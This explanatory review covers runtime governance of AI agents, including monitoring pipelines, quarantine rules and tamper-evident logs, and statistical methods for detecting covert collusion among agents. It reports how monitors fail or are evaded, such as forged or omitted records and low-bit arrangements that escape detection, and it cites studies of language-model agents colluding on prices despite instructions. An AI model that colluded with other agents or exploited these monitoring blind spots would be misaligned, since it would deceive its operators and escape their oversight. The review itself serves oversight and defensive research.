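The lineage entry matters most in the main example, where a rule requires personal data from the EU to stay in the EU. An order agent passes a European customer's details to a shipping agent, which forwards them to an analytics agent in the United States.

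| Transfer | Check at each agent's boundary | With lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Order agent to shipping agent | Passes, because no agent has yet chosen a destination | EU personal data, still within the rule |
| Shipping agent to analytics agent | Passes, because the data's origin is not visible | EU personal data, now in the United States: violation |

This path rule spans three agents. The first two handle the data lawfully, and the breach occurs only when the data reaches the third.

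GAAT has five layers. The agents run in the first layer, each with a set of permitted capabilities and a trust level between 0 and 1. The second layer creates an event for every operation, labels the data, records the lineage and signs the result. The third layer collects the events using Apache Kafka, a system for streaming records between programs. It also verifies the signatures, rejects repeated records, adds historical context and looks for missing events. The fourth layer checks each event against 25 fixed policies using Open Policy Agent, an open-source rule engine. The fifth layer acts on the result and updates the agent's capabilities and trust level.

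If several policies apply to one event, GAAT uses the strictest action and the highest confidence score. The order of evaluation doesn't matter, and adding a policy can never weaken the response. Ten policies that each score 0.05 have a combined score of 0.05 in GAAT, compared with about 0.40 under the formula of Kaptein and colleagues. GAAT's method avoids counting one risk twice, but it also prevents several weak signs from adding up to a strong one.

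GAAT can respond at five levels: allow (0), alert (1), flag (2), redirect (3) and quarantine (4). Quarantine cuts the agent off from the message stream, cancels its access to tools and blocks its network traffic. Repeated violations raise the level:

level = min(4, base + ⌊h / k⌋)

Here, base is the normal response level for that type of violation, h is the number of violations in the agent's recent history, and k is how many violations it takes to raise the response by one level. The half-brackets mean rounding down. If k = 2, a violation that normally triggers an alert triggers a flag once the history contains two violations, redirection at four and quarantine at six.

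The history also includes false alarms. At the 0.9 percent false-positive rate that Pathak and Jain measured, a compliant agent would trigger six false alarms in about 670 operations. If all six fell within the history window, the agent would be quarantined, so an operator has to set the window's length carefully.

A "circuit breaker" also handles sudden bursts. It quarantines any agent with more than 3k violations in a quarter of the history window, and only a human operator can reset it. The formula already leads to quarantine at 3k violations when the base level is 1, so for most violations the breaker adds only the human review in practice.

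### How well GAAT performed

For the main test, Pathak and Jain ran five live agents that used language models to process orders containing EU customers' data. Each of the ten runs had 500 operations, including 25 deliberate violations. These involved missing consent, excessive bias, data leaving its permitted region or unauthorised access. Pathak and Jain also tested four other systems on the same workload.

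| System | Violations prevented | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GAAT | 98.3% | 0.9% |
| Central gateway | 89.4% | 1.8% |
| Checks at each agent's boundary (NeMo Guardrails) | 78.8% | 4.2% |
| Access-control rules (AWS Cedar) | 76.8% | 2.5% |
| Dashboard without automatic enforcement | 27.1% | 0.0% |

The gateway also took longer to act, at 340 milliseconds compared with a median of 127 for GAAT, and a gateway failure would stop all traffic.

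Only 250 of the test's 5,000 operations were violations, and about four of those got past GAAT. For about 246 successes in 250 trials, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 96.0 to 99.4 percent, slightly wider than the 97.1 to 99.2 percent that Pathak and Jain report. Three of the five prevention rates, including GAAT's, also can't come from exactly 250 violations, because any such rate would be a multiple of 0.4 percent. Averaging or uneven runs might explain this discrepancy, which doesn't change the ranking.

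The comparison favours GAAT because none of the other systems had its lineage data. Pathak and Jain acknowledge this and argue that lineage is part of their contribution. They ran NeMo Guardrails with its default settings and acknowledge that a version customised for several agents might do better. The test is good evidence that lineage helps catch violations that span several agents, but weaker evidence for the rest of the design. When Pathak and Jain removed the step that enriches records with context, 12.4 percent of violations escaped, slightly more than the gateway's 10.6 percent.

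Two of the measurements are hard to interpret. A violation counts as prevented only if the system blocked it before the operation finished, yet the dashboard scored 27.1 percent even though it could not block anything automatically. Pathak and Jain also measure enforcement time from the end of the span that triggered it, so GAAT's median of 127 milliseconds is fast enough only if the operation is still running that long after the span ends, as when an agent chooses a destination and then begins a slow transfer.

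Pathak and Jain also report 99.7 percent prevention on 12,000 traces that they collected over 48 hours without injecting violations, and they regard this figure as the most representative of real use. It is probably the share of all traces without an escaped violation, rather than the share of violations prevented. About 37 violations escaped, which is 0.3 percent of all 12,000 traces, and most of those traces presumably contained no violation. Pathak and Jain do not report how many violations there were. GAAT would have prevented 94 percent of 600 violations if one trace in 20 contained one, as in the main test, or 69 percent of 120 if one in 100 did.

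A further test varied the violation rate and has a similar problem. GAAT's prevention rate fell from 99.92 percent when 0.1 percent of operations were violations to 95.83 percent when 10 percent were. But at the lowest rate, ten runs of 1,000 operations contain only about ten violations, so missing one would lower the prevention rate to about 90 percent.

Pathak and Jain simulated the larger systems, of 25 and 50 agents, by generating telemetry artificially instead of running language models. With 50 agents, the median delay was 131 milliseconds, but the slowest 1 percent of events took at least 224 milliseconds, above their stated limit of 200. They estimate the cost at $180 a month for five agents and $720 for 50.

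Pathak and Jain also derived an upper limit of 3.08 percent on the probability of a wrongful quarantine, assuming that errors are independent. The limit held in only 84 percent of 10,000 simulations, because errors often occurred together. A corrected version held in 96 percent. They acknowledge that GAAT's performance against agents that adapt to it is unknown, because all the injected violations followed known patterns.

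### Protecting the record

Compliance records are useful as evidence only if nobody can forge, repeat, alter or remove them unnoticed. GAAT has a separate defence against each.

Every agent signs its events with a private cryptographic key, and the aggregation layer checks the signatures. A valid signature shows which key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but the record may still be false, because a faulty agent can sign a false statement about its own actions. The scheme also fails if someone steals the keys.

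GAAT detected 98.7 percent of forged records in testing, but the share of forgeries that succeeded depended on how it treated operations it could not verify. When it denied them, 1.3 percent of forgeries succeeded and availability fell by 8.2 percent. Letting them proceed did not reduce availability, but 18.4 percent of forgeries succeeded. Pathak and Jain recommend denial for high-risk operations, such as those on EU personal data, which made up 18 percent of the total.

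A copy of a genuine record still has a valid signature, so GAAT must detect repeats separately. It uses a Bloom filter, a compact structure that stores traces of received records. The filter may occasionally flag a new record as a repeat, but it always detects a repeat of a record it still covers. GAAT's filter covers ten minutes and up to ten million records, and it caught 99.1 percent of repeats.

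GAAT uses a Merkle tree to make changes to stored records detectable. The system hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. Changing any record changes this final hash, so an auditor who has kept an earlier copy of the hash can detect the change. The copy must be kept somewhere that the person editing the log cannot reach.

Missing records are the hardest to detect because there is nothing to inspect. According to OpenTelemetry, an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. Pathak and Jain first tried an alarm based on the number of events, which caught 71 percent of omissions. But many agents naturally work in bursts, so a low count often doesn't mean that records are missing.

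A hidden Markov model replaced it and caught 92.3 percent. This type of model describes a process whose stages can't be observed directly, but each stage produces certain events with certain probabilities. The order agent's stages, for example, are starting, validating, routing and confirming an order. The model learned the usual patterns from 8,000 normal traces, which contained about 40,000 events. It calculates how probable each new sequence of events is and raises an alarm when the probability is too low.

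The kettle refund shows why this works better than counting. Suppose that after a denial, the next tool call or message is a request for approval 90 percent of the time, a second attempt 9 percent of the time and a successful refund 1 percent of the time. If the two approval messages disappear from the trace, the 12 remaining records could be an ordinary short task. But a successful refund now directly follows a denial, and the model assigns that step a probability of only 1 percent.

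The 92.3 percent does not reflect the false alarms that the alarm threshold causes. Pathak and Jain set the threshold at the fifth percentile of the normal training sequences, so about one normal sequence in 20 falls below it. If later traffic resembles the training data, 10,000 complete traces would produce about 500 false alarms. In the test that denied operations after such alarms, availability fell by 11.5 percent. New agents also lack this protection at first, because the training data took 12 hours to collect.

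The pipeline's own software needs protection too. Datadog reports that in June 2026 developers filed a batch of security issues, including resource exhaustion and injection, against components of the OpenTelemetry Collector, which receives and forwards telemetry. Datadog advises operators to review these issues if untrusted data can reach the Collector. Telemetry from a customer-service agent contains a lot of text from strangers, so this advice applies to any operator that records messages.

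### Two other designs

While GAAT concentrates on stopping violations, the platform described in *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) mainly produces evidence for auditors. The platform, also called Traccia, collects records inside the application through OpenTelemetry, mostly by automatically modifying the software libraries that call models. It then calculates costs, compares figures such as spending, retries and error rates with limits the operator has set, and raises alerts. Finally, it combines traces, incidents and human reviews in an evidence package that links each record to articles of the EU's AI Act.

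Traccia also looks for guardrails, the safety checks around a model. It recognises them from labels the developer added, signals from the model's provider (such as a content filter that stopped a reply), and keywords in tool errors. If an agent calls a model without any guardrail, Traccia reports this. The method can establish whether a guardrail ran but not whether it works.

Naik and colleagues illustrate the platform with a loan-approval assistant. One guardrail blocks attempts to manipulate the model before they reach it. Another replaces personal details with markers in both the request and the exported telemetry. This protects privacy but makes some rules impossible to check. For example, "[REDACTED_EMAIL]" in a record shows that an address was present, but not whether it belonged to the person who received the reply.

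Traccia keeps human reviews and incident records in a separate database but deletes raw traces on a schedule that depends on the customer's billing plan. A deployer that must keep logs for six months under the AI Act would need a plan that retains them that long. The evidence package includes a hash, but an auditor can use it to detect tampering only if they have an independent copy of the hash, as with the final hash of a Merkle tree.

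Naik and colleagues do not report how many violations Traccia detects. They compare it with eight other products only by features, and they describe its current version as mostly "observe and alert".

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a system that decides how to handle an agent's action before the action happens. A "reasoning plane" checks what the agent intends to do, and controls on four other planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) carry out the decision. The system runs checks at seven points, from when a plan is formed to when the audit record is written. It can allow, deny, pause, defer or roll back an action, escalate it to a person, modify the request, or narrow the agent's permissions.

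The architecture also tracks delegated authority. An agent at the end of a delegation chain has only the permissions that everyone in the chain holds. Suppose a manager is allowed to approve refunds of up to $500 and read payroll files, and delegates a complaint to an agent that is allowed to refund up to $50 and read orders. If that agent passes the work to a helper with permission to refund up to $200, the helper can still refund only up to $50 and cannot read payroll files.

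The check on intentions depends on the agent's runtime, the software that runs its cycle of planning and acting. Plans exist only inside the runtime, so it must submit them for approval. If it doesn't, the other planes become the main defence. In Tallam's design, they block an action unless every relevant control has approved it. This should stop an unsubmitted plan from taking effect, but only in systems where those controls are installed.

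| | GAAT | Traccia | Five-plane architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main collection point | Agents' own code | Agents' own code | Agent's runtime, with controls on four other planes |
| Response | Five levels, up to quarantine | Mostly alerts | Allow, deny or one of six interruptions |
| Published evidence | Test with five live agents | Worked example | Tests of the policy engine |

Tallam's policy engine reached decisions in a few microseconds and calculated delegated permissions correctly in every trial. Its decision time is not comparable to GAAT's 127 milliseconds, which include collecting and transporting the records. Tallam leaves testing the full system with live agents to future work.

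### Fixed rules, network logs or language models

These designs rely mainly on fixed rules, and two papers argue for that choice. Pathak and Jain object that a guard built on a language model adds 200 to 500 milliseconds to each check and cannot be guaranteed to catch everything. Tallam argues that operators should control the effects of an attack instead of trying to recognise it. For example, if a hidden instruction in a web page leads an agent to request a payment it has no authority to make, the request fails whatever the instruction said.

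The objection that checks add delay is weak for agents that use language models. In the kettle task, each model call took between 1.5 and 2.9 seconds. A half-second check on each of the four tool calls would have added two seconds to a task that lasted 36 seconds. The delay matters more for agents that make many quick calls without waiting for a model.

Tallam's argument is stronger, but it covers only actions that require authority the agent lacks. The refund agent must be able to send replies, so no permission check will stop it from promising a customer $500. Tallam accepts this limit and states that the architecture governs what an agent may do, not what a model says.

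GAAT's fixed rules also depend on a classifier, which labels each piece of text as personal data or not before any rule applies. A rule always gives the same answer for the same label, but the label may be wrong. In the 48-hour test, about 13 of the 37 violations that escaped involved text on which the classifier was close to undecided.

Network logs avoid some of this uncertainty. A record of a connection to a forbidden address is good evidence even if the agent's own log omits it, because an agent that can alter its own log usually cannot alter one on another machine. But network logs cannot show whether the right person approved a payment.

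Naik and colleagues argue for reading the content because general monitoring tools cannot distinguish a rise in computing use caused by an ordinary data request from one caused by a successful attempt to make a model ignore its restrictions. They say language models that judge outputs provide "much-needed semantic visibility". They base this on a review of other work, not on a test, and Traccia does not yet include such judges.

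An operator can also combine the methods in tiers, with cheap rules first and a language model for the cases they flag. The retailer's 10,000 monthly refund tasks, 100 of them breaches, show the trade-off. Suppose the monitoring agent receives all of them, the rules flag 80 percent of breaches and 5 percent of innocent tasks, and the language model flags 90 percent of breaches and 2 percent of innocent tasks. If their errors are independent, the results are:

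| Method | Tasks the model reads | Breaches found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Language model alone | 10,000 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Rules, then language model | 575 | 72 | 10 | 88% |

The tiers cut the model's work by 94 percent and nearly eliminate false alarms, but they find fewer breaches than either method alone. The model never receives the 20 breaches that the rules miss, and it dismisses eight of those the rules do flag. A retailer that cares more about missed breaches could loosen the rules so that they flag more tasks, or have the model read a random sample of the tasks that the rules didn't flag.

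A second tier adds little for rules that need no interpretation, such as the $50 limit. When a language model has to judge a reply, the operator can store the model's answer and explanation in OpenTelemetry's standard evaluation fields. A fixed rule can then use the answer, as Kaptein and colleagues propose.

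## Which statistics show that several AI systems are acting together?

AI systems can act alike without any contact. They may run on the same model, follow the same instructions, start work at the same hour or react to the same change in prices. A statistic is therefore evidence of coordination only if the null model of independent behaviour already accounts for these shared causes.

### Why independent systems act alike

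In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a shared model matters. They took 20 language models from 19 developers, deployed each under three prompts, and had the resulting 60 agents bid in simulated auctions for 200 rounds. The agents exchanged no messages. Their bids depended on the features of the order for sale, so Xu and colleagues predicted each agent's bids from those features and correlated only the residuals, the part the prediction left unexplained.

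For two agents on the same model, the residual correlation was 0.110 when the analysis used two of the six order features, and 0.053 when it used all six and their interactions. About half of the apparent coordination came from features that the simpler analysis left out. The remaining 0.053 (95 percent interval 0.030 to 0.078) was associated with sharing a model, since agents on different models had a correlation of only 0.0001.

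A correlation of 0.053 is too small to detect in one pair, because over 200 rounds chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.14 in either direction. The effect shows only in the average of many pairs. It weakened as Xu and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The evidence for that trend is unclear, because they report a p-value of 0.002 in their abstract but describe the trend as short of conventional significance in their introduction.

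Real markets can contain much stronger dependence. Xu and colleagues also studied 24 days of auctions in which companies bid to have their blocks of transactions added to the Ethereum blockchain. The data contained 77,684 bids from 39 bidders. The pairs they treated as honest were so strongly correlated that a monitor allowed to flag only 5 percent of them would need a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. More data would not lower this threshold, because the dependence is real and not a sampling error. One lawful cause is that a company may bid under several names, and they traced 40 bidding identities to 23 operators. But if some of the "honest" pairs were colluding, this threshold is too high.

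### Twelve shared minutes

Synchrony in timing is the easiest statistic to compute. Suppose a monitoring agent notes every minute of the day in which an AI agent makes a tool call. If two agents are active in *a* and *b* of *T* minutes and act independently, the expected number of shared minutes is

a × b / T

Two agents that are each active in 60 of the day's 1,440 minutes should share 60 × 60 / 1,440 = 2.5 active minutes by chance. The probability that they share 12 or more is about one in 79,000 under a Poisson approximation, the usual model for counts of rare events.

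That would be strong evidence about a pair that an investigator already suspected. But a monitoring agent that compares 1,000 AI agents has 499,500 pairs to check (1,000 × 999 / 2). Even if every agent were independent, about six pairs would share 12 or more minutes on an ordinary day.

The Poisson figure applies to agents that are active for an average of 60 minutes a day. If each agent is active for exactly 60 minutes, the probability is about 0.0000027, and only one or two pairs would reach 12 by chance.

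A shared working day affects the expected overlap much more than this refinement does. If all the agents run only during the same eight hours, their 60 active minutes fall among 480, and the expected overlap rises to 7.5 minutes. About 8 percent of pairs, or some 40,000, would then share twelve or more minutes by chance. Jobs that start on the hour and outages that make many agents retry at once also increase the overlap, but by less. An analyst can allow for schedules by calculating the expected overlap separately for each hour and adding the results, but this also hides any coordination over which hours to work.

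### Testing many pairs at once

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to adjust for running many tests, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false alarm among all 499,500 pairs below 5 percent requires a threshold of 0.05 / 499,500, or about 0.0000001, for each pair. In the shared-minutes example, this raises the number of shared minutes needed to flag a pair from 12 to 15.

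A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of flagged pairs that are not acting together. If 30 pairs share 12 or more minutes and about six of them would do so by chance, roughly one flagged pair in five is a false alarm. An operator that has time to investigate all 30 may accept those false alarms to reduce the risk of missing a pair that is acting together.

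Permutation tests need a lot of computation to meet a strict threshold. A test with K shuffles cannot produce a p-value below 1 / (K + 1), because the observed data count as one arrangement. Nineteen shuffles are enough to reach 0.05, but reaching 0.0000001 takes about ten million. Running that many for each of the 499,500 pairs would take about five trillion pair comparisons.

Another method takes less computation. The analyst shuffles all the agents' records together 1,000 times, notes the largest overlap among all pairs after each shuffle, and sets the threshold at the value that this maximum exceeds in only 5 percent of shuffles. This takes about 500 million comparisons, and the threshold already accounts for the number of pairs.

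The shuffle also has to preserve patterns that agents share without coordinating. Moving each agent's active minutes to random times would erase daily schedules, and every pair on the same schedule would look suspicious. The analyst can instead compare agent A's Monday with agent B's Tuesday, which keeps daily schedules but breaks any link specific to one day. An outage that affected both agents on Monday would still look like coordination.

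A second day of data is often the best check. If the six pairs overlapped only by chance, the probability that any of them would reach 12 shared minutes the next day is less than one in 10,000. But a second day can't distinguish a conspiracy from a shared schedule that the null model omits, because both would repeat equally reliably.

### Similar outputs and tool sequences

Similarity statistics can reveal copied text, a common template or a shared plan. A standard measure for text is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of distinct phrases that two outputs share by the number that appear in either. If two replies contain 40 distinct phrases between them and share 10, the index is 0.25. Two refund agents with the same model and the same instructions will consistently score highly on this measure, even if they are not acting together.

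For tool sequences, the analyst needs to know how often independent agents would match. If the possible sequences have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, two independent agents choose the same one with probability

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Suppose 60 percent of refund tasks follow one sequence of tools, 30 percent follow another and 10 percent follow a third. Two agents would match by chance on 46 percent of tasks. Matches on rare sequences are much more informative, since two agents will both use a one-in-1,000 sequence by chance only once in a million comparisons. But a broken tool can force every agent to use the same unusual sequence, so the monitor should check for failures before it reports a match.

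### Outputs that predict a joint result

Agents may coordinate through outputs that do not resemble each other at all. Mutual information measures any dependence between two variables, whatever its form. For an agent's output X and a joint outcome Y, such as which bidder wins, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

where the sum covers every combination of output and outcome. The result is in bits and is zero if X and Y are independent. Suppose that contractor A's cover note mentions delivery dates in half of the months, that contractor B wins in half of the months, and that the two coincide in 90 percent of cases. The mutual information is then 0.53 bits. If the note's wording matched the result in only 60 percent of months, it would be 0.03 bits.

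Estimates from limited data are above zero even when outputs and outcomes are independent. With r kinds of output, s outcomes and N rounds, the excess is roughly (r − 1)(s − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits. For 20 kinds of cover note, three possible winners and 100 rounds, that is 0.27 bits, about nine times the weaker of the two real effects above. Ordinary business also raises the measure. In an honest auction, for example, a contractor's own bid carries information about who will win, because the lowest bid wins.

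A permutation test on identity checks whether it matters which agent did what. The analyst computes a statistic g on the real data, recomputes it after shuffling the agents' names, and reports

z = (g − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across the shuffles. Suppose the retailer has ten approvals agents, and one refund agent sends 31 of its 100 requests to the same one. Shuffled names give an average of 10 with a standard deviation of 3, so z = 7, which chance would almost never produce. But the retailer may have assigned that approvals agent to kitchen goods, which is all this refund agent handles. Shuffling names only among requests for the same type of product would remove that explanation.

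### Communication networks and groups of unknown size

A monitoring agent that records who sends messages to whom can draw a network and look for clusters. If agents i and j take part in kᵢ and kⱼ of m messages, and senders and recipients pair up at random, the expected number of messages between them is

kᵢ × kⱼ / 2m

If two agents handle 200 and 300 of 10,000 messages, they should exchange about three by chance. Sixty would suggest a link, but that link might just be a shared task. Agents that delegate work to others also form dense clusters for legitimate reasons.

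Looking only at pairs can miss a larger group whose members each behave slightly oddly. The group's size and membership are unknown, and 1,000 agents contain about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ possible groups of eight alone. Epidemiologists have the same problem with outbreaks. Martin Kulldorff's spatial scan statistic (1997) searches many overlapping areas of a map for the one with the most surprising excess of cases. A common version of the score for a group is

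F = C ln(C / B) + B − C

where C is the group's total count, B is the total that its baseline predicts, and C is larger than B. Daniel Neill's fast subset scan (2012) makes the search practical. For scores of this type, the analyst can rank the members by their ratio of actual to expected counts, and the best group always consists of the top few. With 1,000 agents, that leaves 1,000 groups to check instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

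Suppose each agent normally has ten denied tool calls a day, and eight agents in a coordinated group have 20 each. Their combined score is 160 × ln 2 + 80 − 160, or about 31. A single agent with 20 denials scores only 3.9, and three or four of 1,000 ordinary agents would reach that level by chance.

A scan that can combine any agents would still miss the group. Among 1,000 independent agents, it could put all those with above-average results that day into one group that scores roughly 190. Spatial scans avoid this by considering only places that are close together. An analyst could similarly limit the search to AI agents that share a tool, a data source or a message channel. The highest-scoring group among ten such neighbours would rarely score above 10 by chance, so the group's score of 31 would stand out.

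### Price screens

Competition authorities have long used statistical screens to choose which markets to investigate. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes regulators of wholesale electricity markets who look for unusually similar prices and for generators that withhold capacity together. The paper also cites studies in which machine-learning models used the distribution and rotation of bids to separate rigged tenders from competitive ones.

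The road-repair bids from the first section would fail one such screen. The second-lowest bid was exactly $6,000 above the winner's in all three months, and the highest was another $3,000 above that. Independent bidders have no reason to keep such regular gaps, although three months is little data and a shared pricing formula could produce the same pattern.

Many other screens test whether prices are above the competitive level, which the analyst must therefore know. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper from a machine-learning conference, points out that demand in real markets is unknown and that many markets have high prices for reasons unrelated to collusion.

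Xu and colleagues show that tests that examine one bidder at a time can also miss bids that move together. Suppose two contractors' bids are each spread evenly between $95,000 and $105,000, and the lower bid wins. If the bids are independent, the city pays $98,333 on average. If they always rise and fall together, it pays $100,000. Each contractor's own bids have the same distribution in both cases, so a test of either contractor alone cannot distinguish them. Xu and colleagues prove this for any test that uses only one bidder's history, provided that the shared movement is drawn anew in every round. In simulations with 20,000 rounds, a set of six single-bidder tests flagged bids that moved together perfectly 2 percent of the time, while a test on pairs of bidders always detected them.

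By the same arithmetic, the city would pay only $97,500 if one contractor bid high whenever the other bid low. Taking turns is therefore profitable only if the losing contractors also bid higher than they otherwise would, and a screen has some chance of finding that change in prices.

### Regret tests

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that needs no competitive benchmark price. It asks whether a seller could have earned more by changing its own prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same. A seller that keeps its price high as part of a tacit agreement gives up profit that it could have made by undercutting its rivals, and this shortfall is called regret. For a seller with unit cost c that charged price pₜ in round t, the regret against a substitution rule σ is

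R(σ) = (1/T) Σ [(σ(pₜ) − c) xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) xₜ(pₜ)]

Here xₜ(p) is the quantity the seller would have sold at price p, and σ is a rule that replaces each price with another, such as "charge $18 whenever you charged $20". Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, is the largest value of R over all such rules.

Suppose a seller charges $20 for kettles that cost it $10 each and sells 50 a week, for a profit of $500. At $18 it would have sold 70 and earned $560. Its regret is $60 a week, and if that persists, the seller fails the compliance check.

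Comparing the seller only with the best single price would be too lenient. In one of Hartline, Long and Zhang's examples, a seller can recognise customers with little to spend. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned more, but lowering only the 0.66 to 0.60 would have. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show that the lenient test also fails without such private information, because a rival can lead some common learning algorithms to charge more than the equilibrium price while both sellers pass. Algorithms with no swap regret resist this manipulation, according to earlier results summarised in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026).

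The test deliberately allows correlated prices, because a definition of collusion that forbade them would be useless. Hotels in a business district, for example, all charge more on weekdays because demand is higher. The test also works on one seller's data, so a regulator does not need every competitor's records.

The regulator needs to know what would have happened at prices the seller did not charge. The 2024 version therefore requires the algorithm to give every price at least a small chance of being chosen in every round and to record those chances. The 2025 version drops this requirement. For prices the seller never tried, it assumes the worst outcome consistent with the data.

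Costs are a harder problem, because the regulator may know only a range. If the kettle seller's cost were $16, it would earn $200 at $20 and $140 at $18, so it would have no regret about not charging the lower price. A regulator that accepts any cost up to $16 would therefore pass the seller even if its true cost is $10. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found the same effect in simulations of learning algorithms that had settled on high prices.

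Failing the test does not prove collusion either. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the test catches sellers whose algorithms make statistical mistakes as well as those whose algorithms have learned to retaliate against price cuts. Bidders who coordinate in the way Xu and colleagues describe may also pass the test. Honest bidders bid imperfectly too and so have some regret, and in Xu and colleagues' simulations the coordinated bidders had no more regret than honest ones.

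### Testing how a pricing algorithm would respond

Past prices don't show how an algorithm would have reacted to a price cut that never happened. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) considers an auditor that can query a fixed copy of each seller's algorithm. For every combination of last period's prices, the auditor draws an arrow to the combination that the algorithms would choose next.

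With two sellers and three possible prices, the graph has nine points. In a competitive market, every point may lead straight to the low-price outcome. In a collusive one, a price cut by either seller typically leads first to a point where both charge low prices as a punishment, before returning to the high price. Most routes therefore pass through that one point, so few points lead directly to the final outcome and the average route is longer.

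Eschenbaum and Meylahn compared these features with the Collusion Index on 1,800 pairs of simulated learning algorithms. The index is 0 when profits are at the competitive level and 1 when they match a monopoly's. The three features had correlations with the index of between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value, so each explains less than half of the variation. The method also misses collusion that a single price cut would end permanently, which accounts for 27 of the 28 strategy pairs it classed as competitive in the nine-point game. It requires algorithms that always respond to the same prices in the same way, which a bidding agent built on a language model may not do.

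### Coordination inside a team of agents

The regret idea also applies to agents that are supposed to cooperate. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) simulates teams that must share out software tasks, schedule meetings or move hospital patients and supplies. Each agent's regret is the best reward it could have had, given the others' choices, minus the reward it received. "Coalition advantage" is the average regret of the agents outside a suspected group minus the average inside it. If two suspected agents have regrets of 1 and 2 and the other four have regrets of 3 each, the pair's coalition advantage is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

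In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues chose two agents at random, gave them a private channel and did not suggest any secret purpose. They ran each of 19 models ten times with the channel and ten times without it. A language model also rated the agents' messages from 0 to 5 for collusion.

| | Messages (judge's rating) | Actions (coalition advantage) |
|---|---|---|
| Average change with a private channel | +0.51 | +0.31 |
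| 95 percent interval | 0.35 to 0.71 | −0.52 to 1.19 |
| Models with an increase | 2 of 19 rose by at least 1 | 11 of 19 rose above 0 |

The private channel changed the agents' messages, but there is no clear evidence that it changed their actions. An increase appeared in 11 of 19 models, but about half would show a small increase by chance even if the channel had no effect on actions. The abstract's claim that most models "exhibit a propensity to collude" is therefore too strong for actions, and the paper's appendix describes the effect mainly as attempted collusion in messages.

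Nakamura and colleagues then ran GPT-4.1 mini 50 times and found a significant gain in advantage (p = 0.022). They had picked this model because its first result was high, and they call the finding exploratory. A Bonferroni correction for choosing among 19 models would require a p-value below 0.0026.

On 36 transcripts, the judge's ranking agreed fairly well with the median of three human raters on a simple question about whether collusion occurred (a rank correlation of 0.67), but less well on two questions about attempts to influence other agents (0.37 and 0.42). The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of that extra room.

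The larger obstacle to using coalition advantage in a deployed monitor is that calculating it requires a list of suspects and a reward function for every agent. Nakamura and colleagues knew both because they had built the simulation. An operator without a suspect would have to test every possible group and correct for the number of tests.

### Combining signals, and a limit on all of them

Detectors of hidden coordination usually combine several statistics, because an arrangement that one statistic misses may show up in another. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, reports that an earlier detector, *Audit the Whisper*, relies on mutual information across repeated runs. That detector was tested on agents without tools, and the hidden codes all came from one fixed family. Ghanem's design is for tool-using agents that belong to different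 companies, where the monitor has access only to messages, tool calls and timing. It combines five signals, and the right-hand column adds an innocent cause for each.

| Signal | What it measures | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information across runs | Whether outputs predict the joint result | Honest bids decide who wins |
| Permutation test | Whether the result depends on which agent did what | Agents have different roles |
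| Wording | Distance from normal text in the same setting | A new model version |
| Timing | Regularity of the gaps between messages | Scheduled jobs |
| Tool calls | Variety of call sequences and arguments | A new tool or template |

A statistical model combines the five signals into one score. Ghanem runs the detector on control episodes without collusion and sets the alarm threshold at the score that only a chosen share of them exceed. A false-positive rate of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 control episodes. That rate is guaranteed only if live traffic resembles the controls, and a model update could invalidate the controls, as it could any baseline.

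How well the detector works is unknown. Ghanem labels all the figures in the results tables as illustrative placeholders, not measurements.

The theoretical part of the paper does not depend on those tables. Let ε be the relative entropy between what a monitor would see with and without coordination, a measure of how different the two are. For any detector with false-positive rate α,

sensitivity ≤ α + √(ε / 2)

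If ε is 0.005 and α is 1 percent, no detector can find more than 6 percent of cases. A monitor that receives only part of the records has a smaller ε, so its maximum detection rate is lower.

The ceiling applies to a fixed amount of data. If the rounds are independent, their ε values add up, so 100 rounds at 0.005 give 0.5 and a ceiling of 51 percent. After about 390 rounds the ceiling reaches 100 percent and no longer limits detection, though a detector may still fail. If ε is zero, collecting more data does not help.

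Statistical tests from outside may not detect coordination that requires agents to exchange very few bits. Suppose three contractors agree once on a fixed order of winners for the entire year. There are six possible orders, so choosing one takes only 2.6 bits. Tests of their later messages will not find the agreement, because it is already complete. The rotation remains visible in the list of winners, so a monitor should test results as well as messages. An arrangement that needed equally few bits and produced results that looked competitive could escape both tests.

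Reading the agents' written reasoning may not reveal collusion. In the position paper's simulations, agents built on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 kept prices above the competitive level even when their prompts told them not to collude. The researchers could also steer the agents toward collusion or competition in ways that another language model could not detect from the reasoning.

### When cooperation becomes collusion

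None of these statistics distinguishes harmful coordination from useful cooperation. Two refund agents that divide a queue of complaints so that no customer receives two replies are strongly coordinated, as the retailer wants them to be. Idowu and colleagues define collusion as cooperation that is "undesired", and they call the difficulty of separating it from useful cooperation the boundary problem. A monitor that is too strict may discourage useful cooperation, while one that is too lenient will miss harm.

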